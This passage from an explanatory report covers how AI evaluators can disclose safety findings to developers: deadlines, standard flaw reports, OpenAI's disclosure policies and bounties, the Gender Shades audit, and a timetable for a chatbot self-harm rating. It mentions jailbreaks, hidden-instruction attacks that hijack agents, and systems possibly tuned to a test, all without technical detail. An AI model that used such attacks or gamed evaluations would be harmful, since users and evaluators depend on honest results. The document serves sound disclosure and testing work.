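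Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the company and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and give the disclosure deadline, but withhold all technical information until later. An AI evaluator can similarly publish a failure rate while keeping a jailbreak private.

No settled standard exists for AI, so the following limits are a judgment about what would suit each kind of finding.

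| Finding | Before publication | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores and ratings | Let the developer correct errors | Four weeks |
| Failing answers to ordinary questions | Let the developer correct errors, and remove dangerous details | Four weeks |
| A failure that puts users in serious danger now | Tell the developer at once, then warn the public in general terms | Seven days |
| A reusable way around safeguards | Tell every affected developer | 30 business days for the method; no extra delay for the score |
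| A software flaw that exposes accounts or data | Follow the usual security procedure | 90 days, or 60 from February 2027 |

The limit of 30 business days matches the EU code of practice's normal maximum for delaying publication. Some details, such as a method of suicide that a chatbot described, should stay private even after the deadline, because readers can judge a rating without them.

### A standard flaw report

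Many researchers who find flaws in AI systems tell nobody, or tell only one of the developers affected. Longpre and Appel summarize a remedy they proposed with 32 coauthors in the 2025 paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The 34 authors came from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft.

One proposal is for testers to use a standard flaw report, which would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and state which of the developer's policies the behavior violates. Tags would help the developer decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the tester would also report how often relevant prompts produce bad answers.

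That last requirement adapts a software report to AI, where one alarming transcript might represent a common failure or a very rare one. The self-harm group could report that a chatbot mishandled 80 of 1,000 prompts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 10 percent, and attach the version, settings and scoring rule. The developer could then rerun the test to check for a similar rate.

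Under the proposal, testers would follow a checklist for good-faith research and responsible reporting, and obey the developer's rules of engagement. Developers would publish those rules and give testers a legal safe harbor unless there is evidence that the testers broke them. Developers would also set up a reporting system that lets testers submit flaws anonymously and track the repair, which a company email address does poorly. The authors also recommend paying rewards for reported flaws, including safety problems that security programs usually leave out.

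Anonymity would be hard to guarantee for chatbot tests. If a report includes exact prompts and times, the developer could search its records for them and find the tester's account. Even an anonymous tester should therefore save the results before reporting the flaw.

The authors also propose an AI Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who needs it, including model developers, companies that build products on their models, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would set a date for public disclosure and handle requests for more time. This would answer the question Nicholas Carlini raised at the 2024 workshop about whom to tell when many products share a model.

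Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower updates and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. To reduce these risks, the center would need to limit each report to organizations that can help fix the flaw and set a firm deadline, since each extra recipient might ask for a delay. Evaluators don't need such a center for ordinary safety scores, because they can email each developer its own results.

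### OpenAI's rules for incoming and outgoing reports

OpenAI both receives reports of flaws and sends them to other companies. It has a policy for each.

| | Flaws that outsiders report to OpenAI | Flaws that OpenAI finds in others' software |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Security flaws in its products, excluding jailbreaks and other unsafe model behavior | Security flaws in commercial and open-source software |
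| First step | OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days | OpenAI checks the flaw internally and reports it privately |
| Publication before a fix | OpenAI asks the reporter not to publish | OpenAI may publish in listed circumstances |
| Fixed deadline | None | None |

OpenAI (2025) asks researchers who report a vulnerability to the company not to reveal it while the company works on a fix. Once OpenAI has a fix or "sufficient mitigation", it works with the researcher to set a publication date. The policy doesn't limit how long the fix may take or describe what a researcher may do if OpenAI stops responding.

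OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives OpenAI more freedom when it reports flaws to other companies. OpenAI usually waits for the other company's consent before publishing, but it may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the company can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if disclosure is essential to protect OpenAI's users or the public interest. These exceptions are sensible, and an outside researcher who reports a flaw to OpenAI could reasonably want the same ones.

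OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains why the company didn't set a deadline for others to fix the flaws it reports. OpenAI was mainly concerned with the work of repair, because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Seventeen months later, Project Zero also expected AI to find more flaws but decided to shorten its deadlines, because it was mainly concerned with how soon attackers would find the same flaws. Both concerns are real, but Project Zero has also tried waiting without a deadline and found that many companies took too long.

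Neither policy covers the self-harm group's findings. OpenAI tells people to report unsafe model behavior through separate channels, and in March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting certain safety flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists three main subjects: harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. An attack that hijacks an agent with hidden instructions must work at least half the time to qualify.

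OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks, but the company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports rewards of up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommended fixes.

The bounty's conditions suit flaws that resemble software bugs, such as the missing parental alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute found. OpenAI could probably trace those to a particular feature and repair it. No single repair would fix an 8 percent failure rate spread across many kinds of prompt, so reporting it might earn nothing, even though it could affect far more people. The bounty is useful for individual faults but can't replace a rating.

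Testers should also check whether accepting a reward restricts publication. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, the rules required participants to keep vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). The safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with some additions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), an invitation-only contest, offered $25,000 for the first single jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the contest's questions on biological and chemical dangers. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

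Secrecy about a jailbreak for biological weapons is easy to defend. But if a testing group agreed to keep self-harm results secret, OpenAI would have much the same power over publication as it has under contracts that require its approval. The group should send its findings as an ordinary report and forgo any reward that requires secrecy.

### The face-analysis audit

Gender Shades, a study of face analysis systems by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is one of the best-documented cases of notice before publication. It tested how accurately three commercial systems identified people's gender from photographs: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. All three were less accurate for women than for men, and least accurate for darker-skinned women.

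The researchers tested the systems in May 2017. On December 19 they sent the companies a draft of the paper that named none of them, and told them the publication date. The companies could not stop publication, but they had 52 days to respond before the named results became public on February 9, 2018. By then IBM had responded with an improved system, and Buolamwini presented IBM's new results alongside the original ones.

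In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives each system's overall error rate and the gap between its highest and lowest group error rates. In 2018, all five systems did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first study | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
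|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the draft. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The 2018 results for Amazon and Kairos were closer to the named companies' 2017 results than to those of the new versions.

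This pattern fits the idea that naming companies makes them improve, but it can't prove it. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might have fallen just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the named companies at random, and larger or more research-minded companies might have improved anyway. Kairos had publicly discussed the first study, so the publicity had reached it too. The best evidence for an effect is that IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their improvements.

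The design also can't separate the effect of private notice from the effect of public naming, because the three companies got both. A trial could separate them by sending private results to some companies and publishing the results of others, but that would withhold safety information from some customers.

The companies might also have tuned their systems to the test. Direct training on the test photographs was unlikely, because the researchers hadn't shared them with any company before the second round. But the first paper gave enough information to build a similar set, and both rounds used the same photographs. A new set would have better tested whether the improvement extended to other faces.

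Evaluators should check a developer's repair independently, as IBM's own test shows. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which its system was at least 99 percent confident. That may be fair if customers discard uncertain answers, but it measures something different from the original score. A report that includes both figures should explain this difference.

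### How the Transparency Index handles disputes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much AI companies disclose about their models and practices. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). A company could therefore decline to write a report and still receive a score.

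According to a summary on the website Starlog, two researchers score each company separately and settle their differences. The companies then see their preliminary scores and can contest any they consider wrong. This process lasts about two months and includes online meetings.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes this final stage as a way to clarify companies' practices and improve their disclosures. A company that publishes a missing document during the two months has become more transparent, so raising its score makes sense. But if a developer repairs 80 failing answers in a safety test after seeing them, the evaluator doesn't know how the new version would handle other prompts. The evaluator should correct mistakes in the original safety rating but measure any repair in a separate test.

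### A timetable for the self-harm rating

The group has several reasons to wait a few weeks before publishing its rating of the five chatbots, and none to wait for the developers' approval. Most of its findings concern ordinary use, so it can move faster than the 52 days allowed in Gender Shades. It could follow this timetable:

| Day | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes testing and saves all transcripts outside its accounts |
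| 1 | Sends each developer its own score, failing transcripts, settings and scoring rule, with the publication date |
| 7 | Tries a second contact at any developer that hasn't acknowledged the report |
| 15 | Stops accepting corrections |
| 22 | Sends each developer its final score and invites a reply of up to 300 words |
| 29 | Publishes all five ratings, the replies and a list of corrections |
| 43 | Publishes how any jailbreak worked, without the dangerous answers |

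Each developer sees only its own results before publication, as in a private security report. The group also leaves its planned retest out of the letter so the developers get no advance notice.

Suppose OpenAI receives 80 failing transcripts and contests 12 of them. It shows that the graders misread three safe answers and that five transcripts came from an account that hadn't yet received the current teen mode, and it asks the group to drop the other four because it has since fixed those failures. The group removes the three misread answers and repeats the five prompts on a correct account, where two fail again. It keeps the four fixed failures because they did occur on the day of the test. The total falls from 80 to 74, and the published failure rate from 8 to 7.4 percent.

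Corrections can also make a score less accurate, because developers have no reason to report mistakes in their favor. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are unsafe. The graders miss ten of them and wrongly fail ten safe answers, so they still count 80. The developer finds the ten wrongly failed answers and has them removed from the count, which falls to 70 even though 80 answers are unsafe.

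To prevent this, a second grader should check the passing answers as carefully as the failing ones, without seeing the first grade. If the group can't check them all, it can check a random sample and use it to estimate how many unsafe answers the first grader missed. The group should also apply any change in the scoring rule to all five chatbots. Otherwise a developer with a large staff could improve its rank by disputing more transcripts.

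If one chatbot gives detailed methods to anyone who asks plainly, the group should tell the chatbot's developer that day, even if the test isn't over. If the developer hasn't fixed the flaw after seven days, the group should name the product in a public warning that leaves out the prompts and answers. Early contact may affect the rest of that chatbot's test, so the group should mark the answers it collects afterwards and report their failure rate separately.

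If a jailbreak worked on three of the five chatbots, the group would report it to all three developers on day 1. It would still publish the scores on day 29, with a note that it was withholding the jailbreak's wording, and would publish the method on day 43. A developer that wanted more time would have to show that publication would seriously increase the danger, and the group would decide whether to extend the deadline.

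A developer may announce on day 29 that it has fixed everything in the report. The group can print that statement beside the original score and test the claim in its next round, using new prompts from undisclosed accounts.
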